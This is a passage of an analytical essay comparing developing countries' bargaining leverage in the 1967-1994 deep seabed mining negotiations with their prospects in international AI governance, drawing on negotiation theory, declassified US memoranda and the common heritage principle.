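# What the seabed treaty negotiations suggest about developing countries' leverage in AI governance

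## The seabed negotiations and the question about AI

From 1967 to 1994, governments negotiated over who would own, manage and profit from the minerals on the deep ocean floor. Most of them represented developing countries, which had neither the ships nor the money to mine several kilometres down. They bargained with a small group of industrial states whose companies were developing the equipment. The developing countries got much of what they asked for in the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (the Convention). They lost much of it in 1994, when a further agreement rewrote the mining rules so that the industrial states would join.

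Artificial intelligence now divides countries in a comparable way. Companies in the United States and China build the most capable systems, and nearly all other governments will live with the results without building similar systems. Some of those governments want a say over safety, some want a share of the technology, and many want both. Whether they can get either depends on their leverage, meaning their ability to change the terms of an agreement by making the other side better off with one or worse off without one. In the seabed talks, which were long and are well documented, countries without a technology bargained with countries that had it. Scholars have rarely compared the two cases, so any lesson for AI has to rest on argument.

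### Manganese nodules and the Area

Manganese nodules are potato-sized lumps of mineral that lie on the ocean floor. Mining companies want the ones that hold copper, nickel and cobalt as well as manganese. Hollick (1984), in *The Oceans*, places these mainly on the deep plains of the Pacific, at depths of 12,000 to 20,000 feet (about 3,700 to 6,100 metres). Their main target today is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of Pacific seabed between Hawaii and Mexico.

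Scientists on the British *Challenger* expedition found the first nodules in the 1870s, and for about eighty years the lumps were a curiosity. Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne (2002), in *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining*, trace the commercial interest to a sample rich in cobalt that researchers brought up near Tahiti in 1957. John Mero, who studied the economics of mining such deposits, circulated a report to the mining industry in 1959 and published a book in 1965 with estimates of how many nodules lay on the Pacific floor and how much metal they held. Many readers concluded that the ocean held a vast reserve of strategic minerals and that mining it might soon pay. (Nandan and his co-authors write as insiders. Nandan led Fiji's delegation at the negotiations, chaired the developing countries' bloc in 1978 and 1979, and later headed the body that regulates seabed mining.)

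The forecast was at best decades early. Hollick observed in 1984 that the same metals were still plentiful on land and cheaper to mine there. Hans Binnendijk, who worked on the subject for the US budget office and National Security Council in the 1970s, called the nodules "a rather silly issue" in a 1996 oral history published by ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections. He suspected that a CIA cover story had misled American officials. The agency had disguised a ship for raising a sunken Soviet submarine as a seabed mining vessel. None of this was clear to the negotiators, who for most of the 1970s expected the nodules to be worth a great deal and bargained on that basis.

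The richest nodule fields lie outside any country's jurisdiction. The Convention gives a coastal state rights over the seabed out to 200 nautical miles from its shore, or further where the continental margin extends beyond that. The seabed past those limits, whatever its depth, is called the Area. It covers about 54 per cent of the world's oceans, according to the International Seabed Authority, which grants mining contracts there.

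### From Pardo's speech to the 1994 Agreement

The idea that the deep seabed should serve everyone did not begin with developing countries. In July 1966 the American president, Lyndon Johnson, warned that mineral wealth must not create "a new form of colonial competition" among maritime nations. A year later Malta, a small island state that had been independent for three years, turned the idea into a formal proposal at the United Nations. The main dates after that are these:

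- **1 November 1967.** Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador, asked the General Assembly's political committee to declare the seabed beyond national jurisdiction "a common heritage of mankind". Pardo proposed an international agency that would hold it as trustee for all countries, and warned that a few technically advanced states might otherwise dominate the ocean floor, with weapons as well as mines. In December the Assembly voted unanimously to set up a committee to study the question.
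- **1968 to 1973.** UN committees worked on principles for the seabed. In 1970 the General Assembly declared the Area and its resources to be the common heritage of mankind.
- **1973 to 1982.** The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea negotiated a single treaty on nearly every use of the ocean, from fishing zones and shipping straits to pollution. Part XI, the part on mining in the Area, was the largest single part and, in the judgement of Nandan and colleagues, the hardest to negotiate.
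- **30 April 1982.** The conference put the text to a vote: 130 states voted for it, 4 against, and 17 abstained.
- **10 December 1982.** Representatives of 119 states signed the Convention at Montego Bay, Jamaica. The United States did not sign.
- **1990 to 1994.** Two successive UN Secretaries-General held informal talks to bring the industrial states in. On 28 July 1994 the General Assembly adopted the 1994 Agreement, which removed some of the mining provisions those states most disliked.
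- **16 November 1994.** The Convention entered into force, and its parties applied Part XI in the rewritten form.

The 1982 vote of 130 to 4 understates the resistance among the countries that were likely to do the mining. Of the four countries that voted no, only the United States objected mainly to the mining rules. Hollick writes that Turkey and Venezuela refused to sign over maritime boundaries, and Israel over a reference to the Palestine Liberation Organization. West Germany and Britain, which shared the American objection, were among the states that abstained.

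### The two sides and the Authority

Developing countries negotiate at the United Nations through a bloc called the Group of 77. The United Nations (2014) dates the bloc's founding to 15 June 1964, when 77 countries issued a joint declaration at the end of the first UN conference on trade and development. Its first ministerial meeting, held in Algiers in October 1967, closed a week before Pardo spoke. The Group of 77 says it now has 134 members and keeps its name for historical reasons. Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, so a united Group of 77 can reach a two-thirds majority on its own.

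The industrial states had no comparable organisation, but many of them shared a stake in mining. Hollick lists consortia with members from the United States, Britain, West Germany, France, Japan, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. By 1983 the consortia had agreed among themselves which company would get which site. The Soviet Union and its allies had their own interests and belonged to neither side.

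The Convention created the International Seabed Authority, based in Kingston, Jamaica, to run the Area. Every party to the Convention is automatically a member of the Authority, which had 172 members at the end of March 2026, 171 states and the European Union (International Seabed Authority, 2026). All members sit in its Assembly, while a Council of 36 takes most of the working decisions. To apply for a contract, a company needs a member state, called the sponsoring state, to vouch for it and answer for its supervision. The United States has never ratified the Convention. It was an interim member of the Authority until November 1998 and has attended as an observer since.

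So far the Authority has issued 31 contracts, all for exploration, 19 of them for nodules. Nobody has mined the Area commercially. The rules that would allow it are still in draft, more than three decades after the Convention entered into force. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) reports that more than 40 governments oppose mining in international waters for now.

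Mining may still start under American law instead. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied in 2025 for a US permit to mine in international waters. The areas it wants are largely the same ones its subsidiaries are exploring under contracts with the Authority, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, writes that the United States "has begun to license" commercial recovery there. That is premature, at least for this company, which said on 9 November that it expected the government's decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

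A separate American sale, easily confused with that application, made headlines in the same month. A private company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, but these are US federal waters and so lie outside the Area (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026). By the end of November a federal court had halted the administration's Pacific mining plans for breaching the Endangered Species Act, according to Common Dreams' *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US* (2026).

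### Who builds advanced AI, and what it takes

In December 2026 the strongest publicly available AI models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. These trail the American models by some months. The United States and China are the leading states in this field, and every other country is a non-leading state. The non-leading states include Britain, France and Japan, which were on the industrial side in the seabed talks, along with almost all of the Group of 77. China often negotiates alongside the Group of 77 at the United Nations, so the old camps do not fully match the division between leading and non-leading states.

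Building a leading AI model takes several inputs, and a country that lacks one cannot easily make up for it with the others. Developers need specialised chips, which a few companies design and manufacture. They install many thousands of these chips in data centres, which need a great deal of electricity. During training, the chips process huge quantities of text, images and code and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Skilled researchers and engineers have to design that process and fix it when it goes wrong. The result is a file of parameters, which the developer can keep on its own servers or publish.

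*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) shows how unevenly countries hold these inputs. It reports that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres, and cites a forecast that training a single prominent model would cost a billion dollars by 2027, more than most research institutions anywhere can afford. It also describes how companies in rich countries draw talent away with salaries and equipment that employers elsewhere cannot match. Many of its figures date from 2023 to 2025, and the industry has grown fast since, so they are a better guide to the pattern than to current amounts. As exceptions, Okolo and Raji note that India is building substantial capacity of its own and that cities such as Lagos, Jakarta and São Paulo have become centres of AI work.

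Using AI takes far fewer resources than building it. The cheapest way is to send requests over the internet to a model on the developer's servers. A country then needs electricity, internet connections, money for the fees and people who can adapt the tool to local work. Many places lack even these. Okolo and Raji report that 27 per cent of people in low-income countries have access to the internet, against a world average of 67 per cent. Models also tend to work less well in languages and settings that were rare in their training data.

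A government can instead download an open-weight model and run it on computers in its own country. This takes chips and engineers, though far fewer than training a leading model would. It also makes the government less dependent on others. A company can cut off access to its hosted model within a day, and its home government can order it to do so, but nobody can recall a model that a country has already downloaded. The copy will fall behind as newer models appear, however, and the country will still need someone to sell it chips.

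### Safety regimes and access regimes

International rules on AI could serve two different purposes, safety and access. A safety regime is a set of rules meant to prevent dangerous AI development or use, with some means of checking that states and companies comply. For example, a treaty could require developers to test each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to let outside inspectors see the results. An access regime is a set of rules on who may use advanced AI models, chips or computing capacity, and on what terms. Examples include a quota of computing time for poorer countries and a licence that lets a country import chips if it does not resell them.

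Safety and access differ in who has to agree and who gains. A safety regime mainly restrains those who build the most capable models, so it could begin with very few signatures. If it works, it protects everybody, including countries that never signed. Leading states therefore have little reason to pay most other countries to join, unless those countries could host dangerous development, supply something developers need, or help check compliance. With access, a supplier can choose which countries to supply, so it can trade access for something else, and a country without access has to persuade the particular states or companies that control it.

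A single instrument can address both access and safety. The chip licence in the example above would also serve safety if the importing country had to report what it trained on the chips. Part XI covered both too. It contained rules on how companies should mine and on protecting the sea, but most of the dispute was about access, and the hardest arguments were over who could mine, who would receive the technology and who would share the income.

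### Why the seabed invites comparison

Power over AI today is distributed much as it was in the seabed negotiations. A few states had companies that might be able to mine the deep ocean, but the many states without such companies could outvote those few in any UN meeting. Developing countries still hold a large majority of votes in the General Assembly, while a few companies in even fewer countries control the chips, data centres and leading AI models.

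Developing countries also had a legal claim to the seabed that they don't have to AI. The seabed lay outside any state's sovereignty, and governments had declared its resources the common heritage of mankind before anyone had mined them commercially, so developing countries could argue that a mining company needed their consent. A leading AI model belongs to the company that trained it, on computers inside some state's territory, and no treaty gives other countries a share in it. What states that don't lead in AI can hope for now depends heavily on how much of the Group of 77's leverage came from that legal claim.

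Pardo doubted the power of votes from the start. In his 1967 speech he argued against letting the United Nations run the seabed, because countries with the technical capacity to exploit it were "hardly likely" to accept a body in which small countries had the same vote as the United States or the Soviet Union. Fifteen years later the conference adopted the Convention by 130 votes, but the United States refused to sign it.

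## What counts as leverage

A majority at a United Nations conference can adopt a treaty, but it cannot make any state join. To influence a state that is free to refuse, a country needs leverage, which is the ability to make that state better off with an agreement or worse off without one.

Both halves of that definition depend on the no-agreement alternative, meaning what a party can expect if the talks fail. In *BATNAs in Negotiation*, Sebenius (2016), who had seen the seabed talks at first hand, uses the textbook term, "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Each side will accept only a deal that it prefers to its own alternative, so a deal is possible only if some terms are better than the alternative for both. When one side's alternative improves, fewer terms are acceptable to it, and the other side has to offer more.

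A party's alternative to an agreement can be a deal with somebody else or, if delay hurts the other side more, staying at the table and continuing to refuse. Both came up in the seabed talks. Sebenius warns that people often wrongly assume the alternative must be something a party does alone.

### Voice, votes and moral claims

A country has a voice if it can speak in a negotiation and expect others to listen. Persuasion goes further and changes what the other side believes or wants. Neither changes what happens to the other side if it says no. American officials faced that limit in August 1976, when they wanted Jagota, an Indian delegate who had turned against the draft seabed rules, to moderate his position. Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, questioned the point of simply asking him. "We have nothing stronger," replied Leigh Ratiner, the chief American negotiator on the seabed,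 according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the briefing.

Votes give countries more leverage than a chance to be heard, but only when the other side needs something that a vote decides. The United States needed the conference to get a general treaty on navigation, so the majority had leverage on that issue. It had less on seabed mining, because the United States could do without the conference's approval if it was willing to mine anyway.

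A moral claim can win full agreement without changing what anyone does. In September 1976 Álvaro de Soto of Peru told Kissinger that every country accepted the common heritage principle and that developing countries therefore wanted joint management of the seabed. Kissinger agreed but added that, until there was a treaty, no international law prevented the United States from mining. The principle could hurt the Americans only if somebody acted on it, for example if a bank refused to lend to a mining company or a government sent a rival ship to the same site.

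Reputation counts as partial leverage. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1976) records Kissinger telling President Ford on 2 September that he had announced concessions to change "the perception that we were at fault". So the United States would make some concessions to avoid blame for a failure, but it did not give up the point it cared about most, its companies' right to mine.

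### Two threats in New York

The clearest exchange of threats came that same morning, when Kissinger met de Soto, Christopher Pinto of Sri Lanka and Helge Vindenes of Norway, whose country was trying to promote a compromise. Kissinger mentioned the meeting to reporters, and the Department of State Bulletin gives its date. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, then classified secret, records the discussion.

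Kissinger began with the American offer. The United States would help finance the Enterprise, the mining company that the new international body was to own, transfer technology to it, and let governments review the whole system after 25 years. In return, it wanted secure access for its own companies. If there was no treaty, he said, "we will proceed unilaterally", and only a few other countries, such as West Germany and Japan, would be able to follow. Later in the meeting he said that, without a treaty, the United States would make agreements with a few countries to avoid naval clashes, and then mine.

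De Soto did not dispute that the Americans had the technology. Committee I of the conference dealt with the seabed, while other committees dealt with matters such as coastal zones, navigation and scientific research. Without agreement on everything in Committee I, he said, "there will be no Treaty", however well the other committees did. He added, "It all hinges on how much you want a Treaty." Kissinger said he was aware of that.

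The American threat rested on technology, the absence of any law against mining, and bills that members of Congress had drafted to license American companies. Its credibility depended on whether the United States would gain by carrying it out. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, gives the general rule that a negotiator should ignore any threat the other side would not want to carry out when the time came.

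Kissinger himself had given reasons for doubt. Some weeks earlier, in the August briefing, he had told his own delegation that American companies "will not go out and mine under an unsettled legal regime" because they needed secure title to a site to justify the cost. He told the three delegates that a single mine site would cost $400 million to $700 million, that mining could not start before the late 1980s, and that proving it commercially would take about 15 more years. He meant to reassure them that the United States could not take all the nodules, but his timeline also meant that the threatened action was more than a decade away.

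His private remarks were mixed. In the week before the trip he told a meeting of government agencies, "We can go out there and start mining now," according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*. But he immediately asked what would happen when countries divided the oceans as they had once divided the world into colonies, and he expected much of the international community to challenge the United States. At the same meeting, Ellsworth, of the Defense Department, doubted that a review after 25 years would deter companies that expected to make a lot of money quickly. Vetter, of the Commerce Department, replied that they would not make it quickly, since the industry needed at least ten years to get started.

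The American threat to pass a seabed law was easier to believe than the threat to mine, but passing the law took longer than the Americans had suggested. Senator Claiborne Pell told the delegates that seabed legislation would certainly go through in the next session of Congress. Two years later, Congressman John Murphy was still urging Congress to enact it, arguing that this would spur the negotiations (Murphy, in *The Politics of Manganese Nodules*).

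De Soto's threat depended on the conference's rules and on what the Americans wanted from the other committees. The conference's mandate was for a complete package, as the American ambassador, Vincent Learson, reminded his colleagues before the trip. The Defense Department cared much more about passage through straits than about nodules, and Ellsworth said that some of his colleagues thought deep-sea mining was "blue sky anyway". Kissinger hoped to settle the other committees' work and split off the seabed, but he saw that if the developing countries noticed, they would ask for more in the other committees.

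Carrying out this threat would have hurt the developing countries somewhat, because many of them wanted a treaty that confirmed their rights over the sea out to 200 nautical miles. But they would have lost less than it appeared, because several states were already claiming such zones without a treaty. Bernard Oxman, an American lawyer on the delegation, noted before the trip that every state claiming a zone already required consent for scientific research there.

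American officials reached much the same view of the two threats once they were back in Washington. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from that discussion records Kissinger asking what would happen if the United States went ahead alone. Katz, a State Department official, thought the developing countries could do little to the seabed talks, where they had nothing to gain without the industrial states. He thought the question was what they would do to the rest of the treaty. Another official mentioned a cable reporting that Jagota believed the United States would never act alone, and added, "They really believe this."

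In September 1976, de Soto's threat was more credible than Kissinger's because it required developing countries only to keep refusing, while Kissinger's required private companies to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on disputed sites. But de Soto's threat depended on the Group of 77 staying united, and it would lose its force if other countries came to treat the navigation rules as binding without the treaty.

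### Tied hands

Both sides also claimed they could not give way even if they wanted to. Kissinger spoke of his "nightmare" that Congress would go ahead on its own, and Pell said his hair had stood on end when he heard of the offer to finance the Enterprise. De Soto said the dynamics of the negotiations prevented the Group of 77 from responding during that session. Muthoo explains why negotiators talk like this. If backing down would do a government serious harm at home, the other side may decide it has to give way instead. If both governments are in that position, the talks can fail even though a deal would suit both.

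The American version of this tactic did not work in 1976. *Seabed Negotiations* (Barkenbus, 1977) describes how the administration and its allies in Congress tried to use the mining bills as pressure. Murphy sent the delegates a press release calling the conference a "sham". Some may have taken notice, Barkenbus writes, but not enough to change the outcome. American officials had assumed that the developing countries would have to accept an offer from the only states able to mine. By then, Barkenbus argues, the Group of 77 cared less about income from nodules than about sharing control of the seabed, but the American offers gave them little control. The presidential election in November weakened Kissinger further, since delegates had reason to wait for a new administration.

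Some evidence suggests that unilateral action made the other side less willing to compromise. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the Soviet minister Kozyrev complained to Kissinger that an American law had hardened the developing countries' positions on the seabed and on coastal zones, though the Soviet Union had its own reasons for saying so.

A threat to mine had more effect when the company making it seemed ready to act. In the early 1970s, officials of Howard Hughes's Summa Corporation repeatedly said that they would mine with or without international rules. Barkenbus reports that this deeply concerned the Group of 77. The company was in fact a cover for the CIA, and when the story came out in 1975 the delegates hardly protested, partly because they were relieved that nobody was about to mine.

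### What consent is worth

A simple example with invented numbers shows how much a country can ask for in return for its consent, and how it can lose that bargaining power without doing anything wrong.

Suppose a mine on the deep seabed is worth 300 to a mining company and its home state if every country accepts the company's title to the site. Without the developing countries' consent, there is a 40 per cent chance that a rival claim or a legal challenge will make the mine worthless, so it is worth 60 per cent of 300, or 180. Consent adds at most 120. If the developing countries ask for more than that, the company is better off taking the risk.

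Now suppose that the few states able to mine agree to respect one another's sites. Because the most likely rivals have promised to stay away, the chance of losing the mine falls to 10 per cent. Mining without the developing countries' consent is now worth 270, and their consent adds only 30.

| | No side deal | Side deal among mining states |
|---|---|---|
| Mine with undisputed title | 300 | 300 |
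| Mine without the developing countries' consent | 180 | 270 |
| Most that their consent can be worth | 120 | 30 |
| Their share if the two sides split that gain evenly | 60 | 15 |

The developing countries have the same votes and the same moral claim in both columns, but their leverage falls by three quarters because others make a deal without them. Kissinger hinted at such a deal when he talked of agreements with a few countries, and the mining states later tried to make one.

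Muthoo's analysis supports splitting the 120 evenly if both sides are equally patient, equally wary of risk, and afraid that the talks might collapse by accident. It gives a different result if one side can choose to leave for good. Suppose that, with no alternatives, the two sides would have split the 300 evenly and taken 150 each. If mining without consent were worth only 140, the company's threat to leave would be empty, since it would get more by staying. At 180 the threat is real, but the developing countries need to let the company keep only 180. They can keep the remaining 120, or 30 after a side deal.

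The example covers only the mine. A state that also wanted the treaty's navigation rules would lose those if the talks failed, whatever it had arranged with other mining states. In the example, the developing countries also get nothing if there is no agreement. This makes them look weak, because almost any offer is better than nothing, but whether they have to take a poor offer depends on how long they can go without an agreement.

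### Who pays for delay

According to Muthoo, the more patient side in a negotiation gets the better terms. Poor countries usually get worse terms because they need the money sooner, and Muthoo suggests that this is one reason rich countries do better in trade negotiations.

Delay in the seabed talks hurt mainly rich countries. While the dispute lasted, companies could not count on secure title to the sites they wanted. Delay was also a problem for the American navy. Ellsworth warned that customary rights of passage through straits were eroding, so the Defense Department wanted to secure them in a treaty soon. Most developing countries earned nothing from nodules, so they lost no income by waiting. Copper exporters such as Peru and Chile even had a reason to prefer delay, since seabed mining would bring them a new competitor.

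Some developing countries were less patient. Ratiner told Kissinger in August that Brazil had been talking to France and Iran about joint mining ventures, which gave it an interest in an early settlement. Waiting was also a long-term risk for the developing countries, because they could demand less for access to the nodules if the nodules lost value. By 1984, as Hollick observed, the same metals were still cheaper to mine on land.

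The two sides' different attitudes to time could also have formed part of a bargain. Pinto proposed to Kissinger that companies get more or less automatic access for some 25 years, after which the system the Group of 77 wanted would take over. This would have given the companies certainty in the years they cared about and the developing countries control later. Kissinger would not promise in advance to accept the Group's system, but he did not dismiss the idea. This is the sort of trade Sebenius has in mind when he argues in *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* that the parties could reach agreements because they differed over time and risk.

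In AI, unlike in the seabed talks, a long negotiation over access would probably hurt developing countries much more than the leading states. Nodules stay on the seabed until somebody collects them, so a country that settles ten years late can still share in them. A clinic or tax office that goes without a useful AI system for ten years cannot recover the benefits it missed, while the developer loses one customer and goes on selling to others. The unsettled law of the seabed discouraged mining during the talks, but nothing similar stops AI companies from building and selling while governments negotiate.

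Delay over safety rules divides countries differently, because the leading states will also suffer if a dangerous system causes harm across borders. They still gain from the delay, since their companies keep working without new limits. Other states carry the risk without that benefit unless they share in the technology.

There is a serious argument that countries lose little by waiting for AI. Models get cheaper to use as they age, and the best open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones. On this view, a country that refuses poor terms today can download something nearly as good for free next year, and a supplier that overcharges will only encourage it to do so.

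Suppose a country would gain 100 a year from the best AI systems and 80 a year from an open-weight model run on its own computers. It would lose 20 a year by refusing a deal for the best systems, so no supplier could charge it more than that for the upgrade. But if the country cannot buy the chips to run the open-weight model, and its older equipment is worth only 10 a year, it would lose 90 by refusing. Open-weight models help a country hold out for a better deal only if it has, or can get, the computers, electricity and engineers to use them.

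Cheaper models do not always shrink the loss from having no deal, either. If the value of the best systems rises from 100 to 200 a year and that of open-weight ones from 80 to 160, a country without a deal is twice as well off, but its loss also doubles, from 20 to 40. How much this matters depends on the task. Last year's model may do nearly everything a ministry needs for translating official forms, but it may not be enough to defend a bank against attackers who use this year's model. The companies that publish open-weight models can also stop doing so.

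The argument for waiting therefore holds for countries that already have computing capacity and want AI for routine work. It is much weaker for countries without chips, which include many that already have the least bargaining power. A government that builds its own capacity gains the services that run on it and can also hold out longer in negotiations. Evidence on how much this has changed actual negotiations is thin. *AI Geopolitics and the Strategic Bargaining Position of the Global South* (Evans, 2026) is a short survey of policy in six regional blocs. Evans finds that governments have moved from talking about AI sovereignty to acting on it, with measurable effects on the bargaining position of developing countries.

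### Four questions

The same four questions apply to any source of leverage, whether on the seabed or in AI:

1. **What can the country withhold?** It must be something the country can actually refuse, such as its signature, its minerals, land for data centres or its help with inspections. Something that others can take without asking does not count.
2. **Who needs it?** A company, its home government and that government's navy may want quite different things from the same treaty. A refusal that hurts only one of them may not move the others.
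3. **How easily can they replace it?** A mine in another country or a deal among a few powerful states can make consent nearly worthless, even when the country that withholds it has done nothing differently.
4. **Whom does waiting hurt?** The answer can change during a negotiation, as prices fall, technology spreads or a government builds capacity of its own.

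## Consent to ownership and the common heritage principle

A company that mines the deep seabed has to work one site for decades, and it wants other countries to accept that the site is its own. Developing countries could refuse, and they based their refusal on the legal principle of the common heritage of mankind.

### What the principle means

Article 136 of the Convention makes the Area and its resources the common heritage of mankind. Under the articles that follow, no state may claim sovereignty over any part of the Area, and no state, company or person may appropriate any of it. All rights in the minerals belong to mankind as a whole, and the Authority manages them on its behalf. Mining must benefit everyone, with particular attention to developing countries. States may use the Area only for peaceful purposes.

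Lawyers disagree about which of these features belong to the principle itself and which only to this treaty. Jain's *Common Heritage of Mankind* (2025) lists protection of the natural environment as a further feature. *Common Heritage as Public Trust*, an American law review article, takes a narrower view. It treats peaceful use, some benefit to humanity and the ban on sovereignty as settled, but the need for an international manager as an open question. The answer affects bargaining because a company can collect nodules without permission if the principle only forbids sovereignty, but not if somebody manages them for all the owners.

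People sometimes use "common heritage" loosely for anything the world shares, but it differs from three other kinds of sharing:

| | Does one user's taking leave less for others? | Who may use it? | Who gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of the high seas (fishing far from land) | Yes | Any country's ships, without asking | Whoever catches the fish |
| Commons open to all (a pasture without rules) | Yes | Anyone | Whoever grazes animals there |
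| Global public good (knowledge of how a disease spreads) | No | Everyone, since it is hard to keep people out | Everyone who uses it |
| Common heritage (nodules in the Area) | Yes | Only holders of a contract from the Authority | The miner, who must share some of the benefit |

The freedom of the high seas still applies to the water above the Area, so a ship can fish there without the Authority's permission but needs it to mine the seabed below.

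A commons does not have to be open to all. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) retells the argument between the ecologist Garrett Hardin and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. Hardin held that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, because each gains the full value of an extra animal while all bear the damage. Ostrom replied that Hardin had described a pasture without rules. She studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, some centuries old, in which a definite group of users made and enforced rules. Part XI also set up a commons with rules, but that commons belonged to mankind as a whole.

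### Pardo's speech and the moratorium

In 1967 the law did not fix where a coastal state's seabed ended. A 1958 convention gave each coastal state rights over its continental shelf, the shallow seabed next to its coast, to a depth of 200 metres or further out wherever the depth allowed exploitation, so the limit would move outwards as drilling improved. Pardo drew on the Japanese lawyer Shigeru Oda, who read the convention as allowing coastal states to divide up the entire ocean floor. Ranganathan's *Ocean Floor Grab* quotes Pardo's warning of "a competitive scramble" greater than the colonial one for Asia and Africa.

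Ranganathan adds that few lawyers thought the law went so far. In 1969 the International Court of Justice based the continental shelf on the natural extension of the land, which left the deep ocean floor outside it. But developing countries already feared a scramble, and that fear helped to unite them. Galindo (2026), in *International Lawyers and the Uses of the Notion of Common Heritage*, explains why the alarming reading suited Pardo. Lawyers could have applied any limit already in the 1958 convention by interpreting it, but if there was none, governments needed a new treaty.

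According to the official record of his speech, the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), Pardo used Mero's estimates to tell delegates that the Pacific nodules held enough copper for 6,000 years at the 1960 rate of consumption, compared with 40 years for known reserves on land. He also warned that uncontrolled mining would hold down the prices of minerals that some countries depended on exporting. Developing countries therefore had reason to want control of the seabed, both to share in the income and to protect themselves from a new competitor.

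Malta had its own reasons for the proposal. When an American congressman asked who had prompted the Maltese government to make it, Pardo answered that nobody had. By his later account, which Galindo cites, Malta's first aim was to gain international attention, its second was to host the new agency's headquarters, and helping poor countries came after those.

Industrial states were polite and noncommittal. Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union wanted further study. The United States repeated President Johnson's 1966 speech without endorsing the Maltese plan, and France questioned the phrase "interests of mankind".

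Two years later the General Assembly tried to stop seabed mining before it started. On 15 December 1969 it adopted a resolution proposed by Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), Ecuador, Guatemala, Kuwait, Mauritania and Mexico. The resolution declared that, until there was an international regime, states and companies were "bound to refrain" from exploiting the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and that no claim to any part of it would be recognised. The vote was 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions, so nearly half of the delegations that took part did not support it. Most of the opposition came from industrial states.

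The United States argued that a moratorium would slow down the technology and push coastal states to claim wider shelves to escape it. Japan argued that the text was pointless because nobody had defined the area it covered. Galindo reports the legal scholar Payoyo's reply that if the boundaries were too vague for a moratorium, they were also too vague for the industrial states to insist that the freedom of the seas applied there.

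### The 1970 Declaration

On 17 December 1970 the General Assembly adopted the Declaration of Principles on the seabed by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. It declared the area and its resources to be the common heritage of mankind, ruled out appropriation by any state or person, and called for a treaty to set up a regime that would share the benefits equitably.

The Declaration drew no votes against partly because it left the hardest questions open. The chairman of the UN's seabed committee said the text reflected the most agreement delegations could reach, but admitted that it was not a consensus. It did not settle where the area began, or whether the future regime would bind a state that stayed out of it. It made all mining subject to "the international régime to be established" and forbade anyone to acquire rights incompatible with that regime, but it did not repeat the moratorium.

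Each side could read the Declaration's wording in its own favour. Developing countries largely treated it as new law, while industrial countries took it as a vague statement of policy (*Common Heritage as Public Trust* describes both positions). If the regime did not yet exist, a company could mine until it did, which was Kissinger's position in 1976. But if nobody could acquire rights that conflicted with the coming treaty, a company that mined early risked losing its site when the treaty arrived.

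Some delegates had complained that "common heritage" had no legal content. Brazil's representative answered in 1969 that "before their adoption, all legal concepts are devoid of legal content". The phrase's meaning would depend on what states agreed, so the treaty's negotiators had a great deal to win or lose.

In 1970 developing countries turned down an offer that might have made the common heritage larger. President Nixon proposed that national rights over the seabed should stop at a depth of 200 metres. Between that line and the deep ocean floor, coastal states would act as trustees, licensing mining and drilling and passing part of the revenue to an international authority, which would distribute it to developing countries. At a conference in Malta, developing countries objected that trusteeship sounded colonial and that the plan mainly served the United States.

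Ranganathan thinks they dismissed it too quickly, since it would have put some offshore oil revenue into the common fund. American oil companies regarded it as a giveaway. By 1982 coastal states, many of them developing countries, had secured wide zones of their own, and an estimated 36 to about 40 per cent of the ocean was under national control. The common heritage was left with the deep-sea minerals, which Pardo called "ugly little rocks lying in the darkest depths of all creation".

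### Articles 136 and 137

The Convention turned the refusal to recognise claims into a duty. Under Article 137, states that join must not recognise any claim to the Area, or to minerals taken from it outside the rules of Part XI. A licence issued only under American law was therefore worth less in a country that had joined. In 1979 Chile had proposed going further by making common heritage a peremptory norm, a rule that binds every state and that no treaty can override. The proposal failed, but parties to the Convention promised never to amend the basic principle.

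The United States had accepted the label of common heritage under Nixon, but in the 1980s it rejected the rules for putting the principle into practice, including the Authority's voting rules, the limits on production and the payments. It had not joined the treaty, so it did not consider itself bound by Article 137. Scholars still disagree about whether the principle binds such a state anyway as customary law. Jain cites the International Law Association, which in 1986 declared common heritage part of public international law, and the jurist Rüdiger Wolfrum, who in 2009 considered the principle customary law for common spaces. Christopher Joyner finds it too indeterminate and too little supported by state practice. Even if it is customary law, a state that objected consistently while the custom was forming may be exempt.

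### Did miners need anyone's consent?

The case that common heritage gave developing countries leverage rests on two premises and a conclusion:

1. Mining companies and their lenders will pay for a mine only if they have exclusive and secure rights to the site.
2. Only wide recognition by other states makes such rights secure.
3. States that can refuse recognition can therefore charge for it.

The best contemporary evidence comes from *Conflict Resolution in the Assignment of Area Entitlements for Seabed Mining* (Broadus and Hoagland, 1984). Broadus and Hoagland worked at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, and one of them interviewed officials from all the commercial consortia in confidence.

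Companies wanted exclusive sites because good nodule fields are limited. Four consortia applied for exploration licences under a 1980 American law, and every area they first requested overlapped with at least one other claim. Together they sought nearly 1.5 million square kilometres, then gave up roughly half to settle the overlaps. Some of the original claims may have been bargaining positions, but the companies still chose undisputed rights over a larger area. By 1984 nearly all spending on exploration and technology had stopped, and securing sites was the consortia's main remaining activity.

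Companies and governments explored without secure title, spending several hundred million dollars before anyone could guarantee them a site. The later halt in spending is weak evidence that they needed title to continue, because the economic prospects for nodules were collapsing at the same time.

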